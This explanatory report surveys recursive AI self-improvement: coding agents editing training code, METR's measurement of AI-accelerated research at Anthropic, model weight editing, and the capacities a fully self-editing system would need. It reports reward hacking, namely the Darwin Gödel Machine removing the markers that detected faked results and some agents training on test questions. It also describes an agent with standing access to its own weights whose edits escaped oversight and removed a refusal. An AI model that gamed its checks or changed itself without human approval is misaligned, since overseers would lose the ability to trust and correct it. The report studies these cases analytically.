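An agent can search over training code much as the DGM searched over its own program. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a coding agent the training script of a small language model. The agent repeatedly changed the script, trained the model for five minutes, and kept the change if the model predicted unseen text better. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. When Karpathy applied these to a larger model, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That 11% saving is stronger evidence than the scores during the search, because the agent had selected the changes for their scores on the smaller model. Karpathy wrote the instructions and chose the measure of success, and the agent's own model never changed.

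Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, worked on code that its successors would use. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a fixed test scores each version, and the best versions serve as examples in later prompts. One target was a routine that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by cutting them into tiles that fit the processor's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the matrix's shape. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tiles, and the researchers checked the rule on matrix shapes they had kept out of the search.

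The rule made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of that time. People had chosen the routine and written the test, and AlphaEvolve then needed days for work that had taken engineers months. Gemini models had thus shortened the training of later Gemini models, but a 1% saving does little to improve the successor's abilities.

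Models also write most of the ordinary code at some companies. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code base, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports a figure above 80% for that summer, and says developers still had to check the code line by line because some of it didn't work.

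The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa calculates that coding agents at least doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

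### Post-training and evaluation

After its main training run, a model can continue a text but isn't yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to post-train several small open models. The best agent's versions averaged 23.2% on a set of tests, while the versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. An agent could beat the developers on a narrow goal. One trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. People still decided what a model should be rewarded for and what it should refuse.

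In February 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". It said its engineers had used early versions to find bugs in the training run, manage deployment and diagnose test results. OpenAI gave examples of this help but no measurement of how much time it saved. Its more ambitious goal is to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment, and the company says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

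Models can run thousands of tests and sort the failures, but deciding whether a new model is really better is harder to automate. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Schlak that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. If a model can't verify its own work, self-improvement may stop after one round.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

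The total effect of all this help could be large or very small. The best outside estimate of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw internal surveys, figures on computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 key staff.

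The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affected this estimate, since an earlier Anthropic calculation without the newest ones gave 1.7. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

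METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in the progress of late 2025, and progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

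Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model gave far higher figures in informal polls, estimating on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, but METR (2026) still warned in an update to that research that such self-reports can be quite unreliable.

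The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. The index relies on tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Research also includes plenty of messier work, and Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on such work may be slower.

Anthropic could redact anything it considered sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can therefore see the benchmark trend but must largely take METR's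 word for its cause. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

### The threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for this kind of progress. There are two ways to meet it. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

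- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would see without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, a combined factor of 9. Two years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate requires a factor of 81 in one year. The policy distinguishes this from doubling each researcher's productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate.

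In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found this conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR later concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

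On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's grounds, which were its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the filing made a forecast, while the safety document covered a single model.

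The announcement adds little evidence that research had already doubled in speed, but it shows that Anthropic expected a doubling soon enough that it applied its rules. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment, read the same policy and thought Anthropic had probably already passed the policy's threshold.

### Whether this is self-editing

Mythos 5.2 keeps its weights whatever it contributes to the next Claude, which is a different model. The DGM's edits also went into new agents and left the parent unchanged, so changing a different model can still be a form of self-editing. The idea of self-improvement through descendants is much older. Ren and colleagues trace concrete self-improvement algorithms to a 1987 framework of Schmidhuber's, in which a system produces and evaluates modified descendants of itself. A model trained from scratch inherits less than an edited copy does,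 though it usually inherits much of the code, data and method.

The role of people is a better reason for doubt. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an update that the system itself brings about, by both obtaining the change and committing it. At AI companies, models help obtain the change, but people commit it. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote in October 2025 that the company was "not yet at 'self-improving AI'" but had AI that improves parts of the next AI with increasing autonomy. A year later, METR still found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

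Calling the model self-editing would therefore credit it with decisions that people make. The company as a whole, including its staff and models, does edit itself, as companies did before AI. But now models propose many of the changes and do much of the work, while people choose the goals and decide what to adopt.

The evidence for recursion is still stronger here than in SelfWrite or *Self-WSP*, because METR measured the rate at which scores rise, while those experiments measured the scores themselves. If AI help explains most of the increase in that rate, newer models must be contributing more to research than older ones did. That condition is the weak point of the argument, since it depends on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

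### What limits the loop

Training runs take time that faster coding can't remove, and this limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, a model might take 90 days to prepare and 60 days to train. If AI does the preparation ten times as fast, the total falls from 150 days to 69, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant preparation would make the process only 2.5 times as fast.

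Anthropic's training runs suggest a delay of a month or two between new models. Three of its unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The DGM, by comparison, produced a new agent about every four hours. Companies can shorten the delay by testing ideas on small models and using unfinished versions, but some ideas work only at full size.

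Computing power limits how many ideas a company can test. A model can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but they have to share processors with one another, the main training run and paying customers. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. METR's finding that compute growth had not sped up shows that research can accelerate without faster growth in compute, but not that research would keep its pace if compute stopped growing.

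METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result.

Research judgement is harder to measure than either. It includes choosing which problem to work on, noticing that a promising result is an error, and deciding when a small experiment justifies a very expensive one. Yang said in June 2026 that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Judgement may improve more slowly than coding, because a good choice of research direction can take months to show results and provides very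 little reward signal for training.

Forecasts depend largely on how long people expect that limit to last. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the DGM paper, told Schlak the odds of self-improving AI were about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such systems. After METR's report, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or new bottlenecks could appear.

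## Whether learned systems are easier to edit than hand-written ones

Two cases suggest that learned systems are much easier to edit than hand-written ones. Lenat needed six years to find a format in which EURISKO's rules could be edited without breaking. In November 2026, a language model with 0.8 billion weights got better at mathematics by changing 16 of its own numbers.

Four arguments support the view that learned systems are easier to edit than hand-written ones. Training can change behaviour that nobody understands, training code is short, networks tolerate small changes, and language models can now do the editing. All four are partly right, but the last applies at least as well to ordinary code.

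### Training without understanding

A programmer who wants to change how a hand-written program behaves has to find the lines responsible. Gradient descent can train a neural network without anyone finding the weights responsible, so in principle it can change any behaviour that people can score.

Search can also use a score to improve ordinary code, as EURISKO did with its fleets. But a score on a 1,000-line program shows only whether the last change helped, not which line to change next.

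The method is only as reliable as the score it uses. The DGM agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect faked results, without fixing the underlying fault. Reinforcement learning also needs some successful attempts to strengthen, so it can do little when a model never succeeds at a task.

The training code can be very short, since the basic rule of gradient descent fits on one line. An editor can read all of a small training script, as Karpathy's agent did, and a change of one line there can affect every weight in the next model. At a large company, though, training also requires a great deal of other code to prepare the data and divide the work among thousands of processors. Short code is also no quicker to test. Karpathy's agent needed a training run for every change it tried.

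### Random changes to weights and to code

If networks tolerate small changes, random edits should usually do them little harm. *Self-WSP* tested this with 352 random edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each edit set a random block of weights to zero, multiplied it by a number or replaced it with random values. Of these edits, 250 had no measurable effect on the GSM8K score, 78 clearly lowered it and 24 clearly raised it.

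Ling and colleagues counted a change as clear if it fell outside the middle 90% of the unedited model's own variation. By that standard, about 18 edits with no real effect would seem to help by chance. The 24 apparent improvements are barely more than that, while the 78 harmful edits are far more than chance would produce.

Ordinary programs also tolerate random edits better than their reputation suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped random statements and machine instructions in 22 programs, changing only code that the programs' tests run. More than a third of the altered programs still passed every test. Weak tests explain some of this, but an average of 26.7% still passed for four sorting programs with complete test coverage. Schulte and colleagues also checked 35 surviving versions of one sorting program by hand, and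 all sorted correctly. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reports lower rates in six Java projects, where almost half of the altered programs did not compile.

| What was changed | Random changes | Share with no measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, tested on GSM8K | 352 | 71% |
| 22 ordinary programs | At least 200 of each kind per program | 36.8% on average, 21.2% at the lowest |
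| Six Java projects | 180,207 | 13% of all changes, 24% of those that compiled |

The network did better than the program, but the comparison favored it. One statement is a sizeable part of a 38-line sorting program, whereas a million weights are only about an eighth of one percent of this model, and the largest edits did the most damage. A program also counted as broken if it failed a single test, while the model could lose a few points and still count as unharmed. The original Qwen solves only about 12% of GSM8K, so even an edit that destroyed it would not lower its score by much.

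A better reason to think networks are easier to change is that a change to a weight can be any size. An editor can halve the change and see whether the harm shrinks faster than the benefit, which isn't possible with a swapped line of code.

Random changes can repair ordinary code. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 randomly altered versions of each that still passed the original tests. For eight of the programs, a test they had held back showed that at least one version also fixed the bug.

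### Improvements found by guessing

Random edits may help more often in larger models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little random noise to every weight of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often a noisy copy beat the original on a given task. Most of the copies that improved were specialists, and the noise that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

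Gan and Isola then made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of training compute. They concluded that a large trained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts, close enough to find by random guessing.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains and then got similar ones without changing any weights. Each copy of a frozen model was given only its own fixed, random preferences for some output tokens over others. With the same selection and voting, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting varied answers, dropping the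 worst copies and voting.

Voting also requires the system to run 50 models for every question instead of one improved model. When Dufour and colleagues averaged noisy versions into a single network, it scored 62.0%, slightly below the original.

Small random changes to a trained model's weights can sometimes improve it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a search that tried 300 random changes at several noise levels and retested the 20 best on new questions. The search found real improvements on GSM8K in 12 of 18 models, but none in any model for the three behaviours that only a narrow range of weights produces. Random search works when many different changes would help, as with Qwen's loops, which almost any disturbance in the right place can break.

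### An editor for both kinds of system

Language models are far better editors than EURISKO's heuristics were, but this doesn't show that learned systems are easier to edit than hand-written ones. Language models can also rewrite ordinary Python, as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Language models may still be better at writing code than weights. Claude Opus 5's Breakout program, for instance, scored far higher than its Breakout network. One likely reason is that language models train on a great deal of code, much of it with comments and a history of corrections, but very few weights with explanations. Neural networks have therefore made hand-written systems easier to edit as well.

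### Behaviour without modules

Programmers divide a large program into named parts so they can change one without reading the rest. Training gives a network no such divisions, and the same weights usually serve many purposes.

The position of a weight has no fixed meaning. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that a network computes the same function if two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections. The small Qwen model has blocks of 3,584 neurons, and the number of ways to order one block has more than 11,000 digits. Programmers can identify the function a software patch changes by name, but an edit to "neuron 212" in one network makes no sense in another that was trained separately.

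Networks do have some internal structure. Astra and Claude both found copying heads, and researchers have traced many facts to particular layers. Researchers might also be able to build in more structure. *Towards Self-Editing Models* suggests a network made of modules with stable connections, like the functions in a program, and a controller that creates, combines and replaces the modules. The post proposes this as a research direction and has no experiment to support it.

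### Changing a single fact

The most thorough research on targeted weight edits concerns facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Test edits typically insert a false fact, such as the Louvre being in Rome instead of Paris, because a false fact can't already be in the model.

As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns keys into values:

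1. It records the key k, which is the input to W when the model reads "the Louvre".
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v that would make the model answer "Rome".
3. It adds a rank-1 edit to W, so that k now produces v.

For a key of length 1, the simplest such edit is:

W' = W + (v − Wk) ⊗ k

Suppose the Louvre's key k is (0.8, 0.6), W turns it into (1, 0), which means Paris, and Rome is (0, 1). The edit is then (−1, 1) ⊗ (0.8, 0.6). If another museum's key is (1, 0), its overlap with the Louvre's key is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the edit moves its output by 0.8 × (−1, 1), which is most of the way from Paris to Rome. The edit doesn't change the output for a key with no overlap, such as (0.6, −0.8).

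Real editing methods reduce this effect by making the change that least disturbs a large sample of other keys, but they can't remove it entirely when thousands of keys overlap.

The opposite problem is that an edit often fails to change related facts that it should. ROME needs two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same fact stated in reverse, because the two are stored separately. MEMIT, an extension from the same group that can insert thousands of facts at once, has the same limit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gives the example that "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

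Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact also updates the facts that depend on it. If a model is edited to say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, for instance, its answer about which league he plays in should change too. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. In most of the failures they examined, the model gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer, rather than keeping its old answer.

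A hand-written program can get this right automatically:

`league = league_of[team_of["Messi"]]`

If a hand-written program works out the league from the team, changing the team also updates the league. This depends on good design. If the programmer had stored the league separately, changing the team could leave the league wrong, which is the same problem ROME has.

Cohen and colleagues got better results by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", than by editing the weights. With a 7-billion-weight model, this beat ROME by 29 points. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and larger ones handled ripple effects better, but the result still suggests that the scaffold is often a better place than the weights to store a new fact.

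### Damage from thousands of edits

Side effects also add up over a long series of targeted edits, as they did with SEAL. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described how a model usually loses earlier edits and neighbouring facts slowly, then suddenly stops working. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), a Llama model received 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. It was stable in the early rounds but deteriorated rapidly after the tenth, until almost nothing worked.

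Better methods postpone or prevent the collapse. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that limiting the growth of the edited weights kept a model usable through 20,877 edits, while earlier methods typically failed within 4,000.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why some methods keep working through more edits than others. If a method ignores its earlier edits, each new edit can increase the size of the weights by at most a fixed amount, so the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of edits. If a method protects earlier edits, the most that each edit can add shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of edits so far, and the worst-case total grows like 1 + log t. After 10,000 edits, that is about 10 units, compared with 10,000 for the first method, though the units differ somewhat.

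Their own method keeps the original weights and a running summary of every key edited so far. For a single layer, each edit therefore produces the same weights as making all the edits so far together, and the total growth stays below a fixed limit.

After 10,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, 91.3% of the new facts were in place. The model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 72.5% after 1,000 edits. It had not collapsed, but the edits still had side effects. On a measure of whether unrelated answers had stayed the same, the model scored only 8.8%. That score was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so most of the problem either arose early or reflects a very strict measure.

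Some side effects don't appear in the usual tests. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to another Qwen model with a cautious form of LoRA, and its MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. Anand then gave it questions about facts that the edits hadn't changed, together with one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before the edits to 47.1% after them. Real searches rarely return such a misleading mixture, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

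Random noise of the same size in the same layers did almost no harm to the model's judgement of documents. A network's tolerance for random changes is therefore weak evidence of whether it can tolerate deliberate ones, because an edit has to make a large change in a direction the model uses, and random noise has no particular direction.

In three of Anand's five combinations of model and method, MMLU scores fell to chance. These models all still passed the test of whether the edits had worked.

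### The cost of retraining and the source of ability

Retraining can avoid the problems of piling one edit on another, but it is expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a 27-billion-weight model and 10 trillion tokens, an illustrative amount, that is:

6 × 27 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Training the model from scratch would take 47 days on a thousand processors that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. By the same estimate, fine-tuning the finished model on a million tokens takes one processor about seven minutes. A system could therefore fine-tune itself hundreds of times in a weekend, but it could try a new architecture at full size only a few times a year. Recompiling a hand-written program usually takes seconds or minutes.

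A related objection is that most of a network's ability comes from its data and computing power, neither of which an editor can create by rewriting code. Gan and Isola illustrate this with a small network that continues curves. Before training, none of 1,000 random changes made it useful. After it had trained on many kinds of curve, some of the changes made it continue a straight line well, because training had already created that ability.

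One reply is that an editor can improve how a company uses its data and processors, as Moonshot's rewording and AlphaEvolve's faster routine did, and that such savings multiply. The objection also applies to hand-written systems. After EURISKO, Lenat turned to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because clever rules with little knowledge behind them had stopped producing discoveries.

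### Too many weights to read

Before an editor can choose a change, it has to inspect what is there. Kundu measured how many tokens Claude needs to read weights as text. The most compact format, which rounds each weight to two decimal places, took about 2.6 tokens per weight:

- **0.8 billion weights:** about 2 billion tokens, or roughly $8,000 at the price Kundu paid
- **27 billion weights:** about 70 billion tokens, or roughly $280,000

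A model that accepts a million tokens at a time could take in about 385,000 weights, or 0.05% of the smaller model. The 22 programs that Schulte and colleagues tested total about 159,000 lines of C. At ten tokens a line, that is 1.6 million tokens, so the same model could process all of them in two inputs.

An editor of weights must therefore take samples or compute summaries. The small model in *Self-WSP* had only a few values and statistics to work with. Astra's access to Python was much more powerful, because a few lines of code can search every weight for a pattern.

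But a summary shows only what its designer thought to measure. Listing the largest weight in each matrix exposed the damage that Fan and colleagues had planted in a copy of Qwen, though it would not reveal a hidden trigger made of normal-sized weights. People don't read every line of a large program either, but they can use its names and comments to decide where to look.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Chalmers on editability

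In his early work, Yudkowsky assumed that a self-improving AI would be able to read its own code. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007) describes a "seed AI" designed from the start to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Such an AI needs code with a structure it can understand.

Yudkowsky saw neural networks as a poor fit for careful design. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he complained that their users have no idea how the networks reach decisions. By 2022, when he wrote *AGI Ruin*, the leading AI systems were neural networks, which he called "giant inscrutable matrices". He worried that people couldn't check what such a system was planning. The same opacity is an obstacle to a network redesigning itself, since having the weights isn't enough to understand them. This didn't reassure Yudkowsky, because ordinary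 training might make a system dangerous even if it didn't understand itself.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed editability among the advantages of digital minds. If a brain were copied into software, an experimenter could add neurons to one region, or make them more excitable, and observe the effect, which would be very hard in a living brain. Much weight editing also works by making a change and observing the effect. But Bostrom was comparing software with biology, so his argument applies equally to learned and hand-written programs.

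Bostrom also expected a seed AI to rely at first on trial and error and help from its programmers, and only later to understand itself well enough to design new algorithms. The self-editing experiments of November 2026 are much closer to the first stage.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, asked whether people can improve the method that produces an AI, rather than the AI itself. *The Singularity* (2010) calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, because doing more of it doesn't produce more intelligent people. Machine learning probably is, since people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

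This is the best case for learned systems, and it describes how AI companies have made progress. No one has to understand the weights, but better methods and longer training must keep producing improvements, and each extension requires retraining.

### Changing a system and improving it on purpose

Learned systems are easier to change in the sense that gradient descent can nearly always find a small adjustment to their parameters that improves the score. No such general procedure exists for hand-written systems.

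To improve a system on purpose, an editor also has to predict what a change will do, including to things it isn't trying to change. This is still easier with ordinary code. A programmer could have predicted the benefit of the DGM's `str_replace` tool before any test. The effects of Claude's edits to the "Wait" token are nearly as predictable, because that part of the network has a known meaning. The small Qwen model's best edits, which had copied numbers and false explanations, are far less predictable.

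The advantage of code shrinks as programs grow, and few people could predict every effect of a change to a million-line system. Tools for finding the cause of a behaviour inside a network are improving too. For now, though, an editor of weights has to discover most side effects by testing and can miss those it doesn't think to test for.

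## What a fully self-editing system would need

A fully self-editing system would need eight capacities to read all of its parts, propose, apply, test and adopt changes to them, and repeat the process. An experimenter could test for each capacity.

### Eight capacities and how to test them

1. **Access**, for reading and applying. The system can read and change its weights, scaffold, training data, training code and architecture. An experimenter picks any part and a new value for it, and the system has to make that change and no other.
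2. **Self-model**, for proposing. The system can predict what an edit will do. It forecasts the results of, say, 50 edits before anyone runs them, including effects on tasks the edits weren't meant for. Its forecasts have to beat the guess that nothing will change.
3. **Proposals**, also for proposing. The system's edits do better than random edits that go through the same checks, with the same number of tries.
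4. **Test**, for testing. The acceptance test resists cheating, and a gain on it predicts gains elsewhere. Experimenters can reward agents for cheating to see whether they manage it, and compare gains on the test with gains on held-out tasks.
5. **Compute**, for applying and testing. The system controls enough computing power to make and check the edits it proposes.
6. **Lasting skill**, for repeating. The successor edits at least as well as its parent when both get the same editing job and the same notes.
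7. **Goals**, also for repeating. The successor makes the same choices as its parent in situations that played no part in the editing, especially where a higher score would conflict with the goal.
8. **Authority**, for adopting. A successor that passes goes into service without a person approving it.

A system can propose good edits without a self-model, for instance if it has learned from many trials which kinds tend to work.

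The marks in this table show which kinds of edit each case allowed. A question mark means nobody measured the capacity, and a dash means it doesn't apply. Several marks are judgement calls.

| Case | Access | Self-model | Proposals | Test | Compute | Lasting skill | Goals | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Partly | Partly | ? | No | Yes | ? | ? | Partly |
| Gödel machine, on paper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
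| SEAL | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Partly | No | ? | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | Partly |
| Astra editing small Qwen | No | Partly, of Qwen | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing itself | Partly | Partly | ? | Partly | Yes | ? | ? | Partly |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B editing itself | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly |
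| SelfWrite | Partly | ? | ? | Partly | Yes | ? | ? | Partly |
| Irregular's agent | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes |
| Models at AI companies | Partly | ? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

### The gaps

Apart from the Gödel machine, no case has a full self-model or a sound test. Irregular's agent had more authority than most but one of the weakest tests, which failed to catch leaked data and the loss of a refusal. AI companies test their models far more thoroughly, but people there decide what to release.

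Limited access is the easiest gap to close, because people set the limits and an operator could lift them in minutes. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* banned edits to the output layer, the input embedding and the last normalisation step. Kundu gave Claude the small Qwen model's weights, configuration, vocabulary and training problems, and set rules about what Claude could run.

A sound test of whether an edit helps is much harder to supply. In *Self-WSP*, when the loop tested edits on batches of 32 practice questions, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered the model's accuracy on separate validation questions. With 128 questions per batch, a third of such rounds on competition mathematics still lowered it. Larger batches make an edit less likely to pass by luck, but they don't reveal harm to abilities that the questions don't test.

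Among the weight-editing experiments, only Astra's proposals clearly beat chance. On MATH-500, the best of Ling and colleagues' single random edits scored 14.0%, and Astra's best edit scored more than three times as high.

Computing power is sufficient for small edits. The sessions behind Qwen3.5-27B's largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. But none of these experiments had the resources to retrain a model of that size from scratch, which a new architecture would require.

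A model seems to keep its editing skill after small edits, since the edited model in *Self-WSP* proposed changes about as well as a frozen editor. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that acts in an environment and edits its own weights between periods of work. The agent went through many rounds without collapsing and improved on tasks it had never seen. These results are encouraging about the agent's work, but they don't directly measure how well it edits.

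### The argument for a complete self-description

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that a system can direct changes to all of its own parts only if it contains a complete description of itself.

Their argument builds on work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design combines a machine that builds whatever a blueprint describes with a blueprint of the machine itself. The machine first follows the blueprint to build the copy, then duplicates the blueprint so that the copy has one too. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

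The software version computes its successor like this:

successor = M(V(f(own code)))

Here f simulates the program for a limited number of steps, V evaluates the result, and M rewrites the code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can work on its own code in this way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that such a program could turn into any other program over a series of steps. They then prove that a system with full control over its own code must contain a description of itself, given two assumptions:

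- Nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code.
- The system computes every change itself, though it may use outside information such as a reward.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the system can write anything to any part of itself and leave the rest as it was.
2. One possible edit changes nothing. To carry it out, the system has to produce a successor identical to itself, so it must be able to write out its complete code.
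3. The code has to come from inside the system. But a program of 1,000 characters can't contain all 1,000 as one of its parts, because a part is shorter than the whole.
4. The system must therefore hold a description of its working part, plus a routine that expands the description, like von Neumann's machine with its blueprint.

Step 2 assumes that the system writes out each successor in full, but a system that edits itself in place needs only an address and a new value for each change. Schmidhuber's 1993 network changed its weights that way, without a description of the rest of the network.

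The assumption about outside supply also excludes nearly every real system. When an operator gives a model its weights, as in the experiments of November 2026, the theorem no longer applies and the model needs no internal description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reply that such a system isn't autonomous, because it still depends on outside help. That is fair for a session that researchers set up, but less convincing for an agent like Irregular's, which had standing access to the file containing its weights and wouldn't need anyone to supply the file again before each edit.

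A complete description is also much less than a self-model. A program can print its own code without being able to predict what a change to that code would do, and we can learn very little from a file of 27 billion weights alone. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore also want the system to simulate itself. They call the level of self-knowledge it needs the "introspection threshold" and conjecture, but do not prove, that self-improvement below this threshold stalls or depends on outside help.

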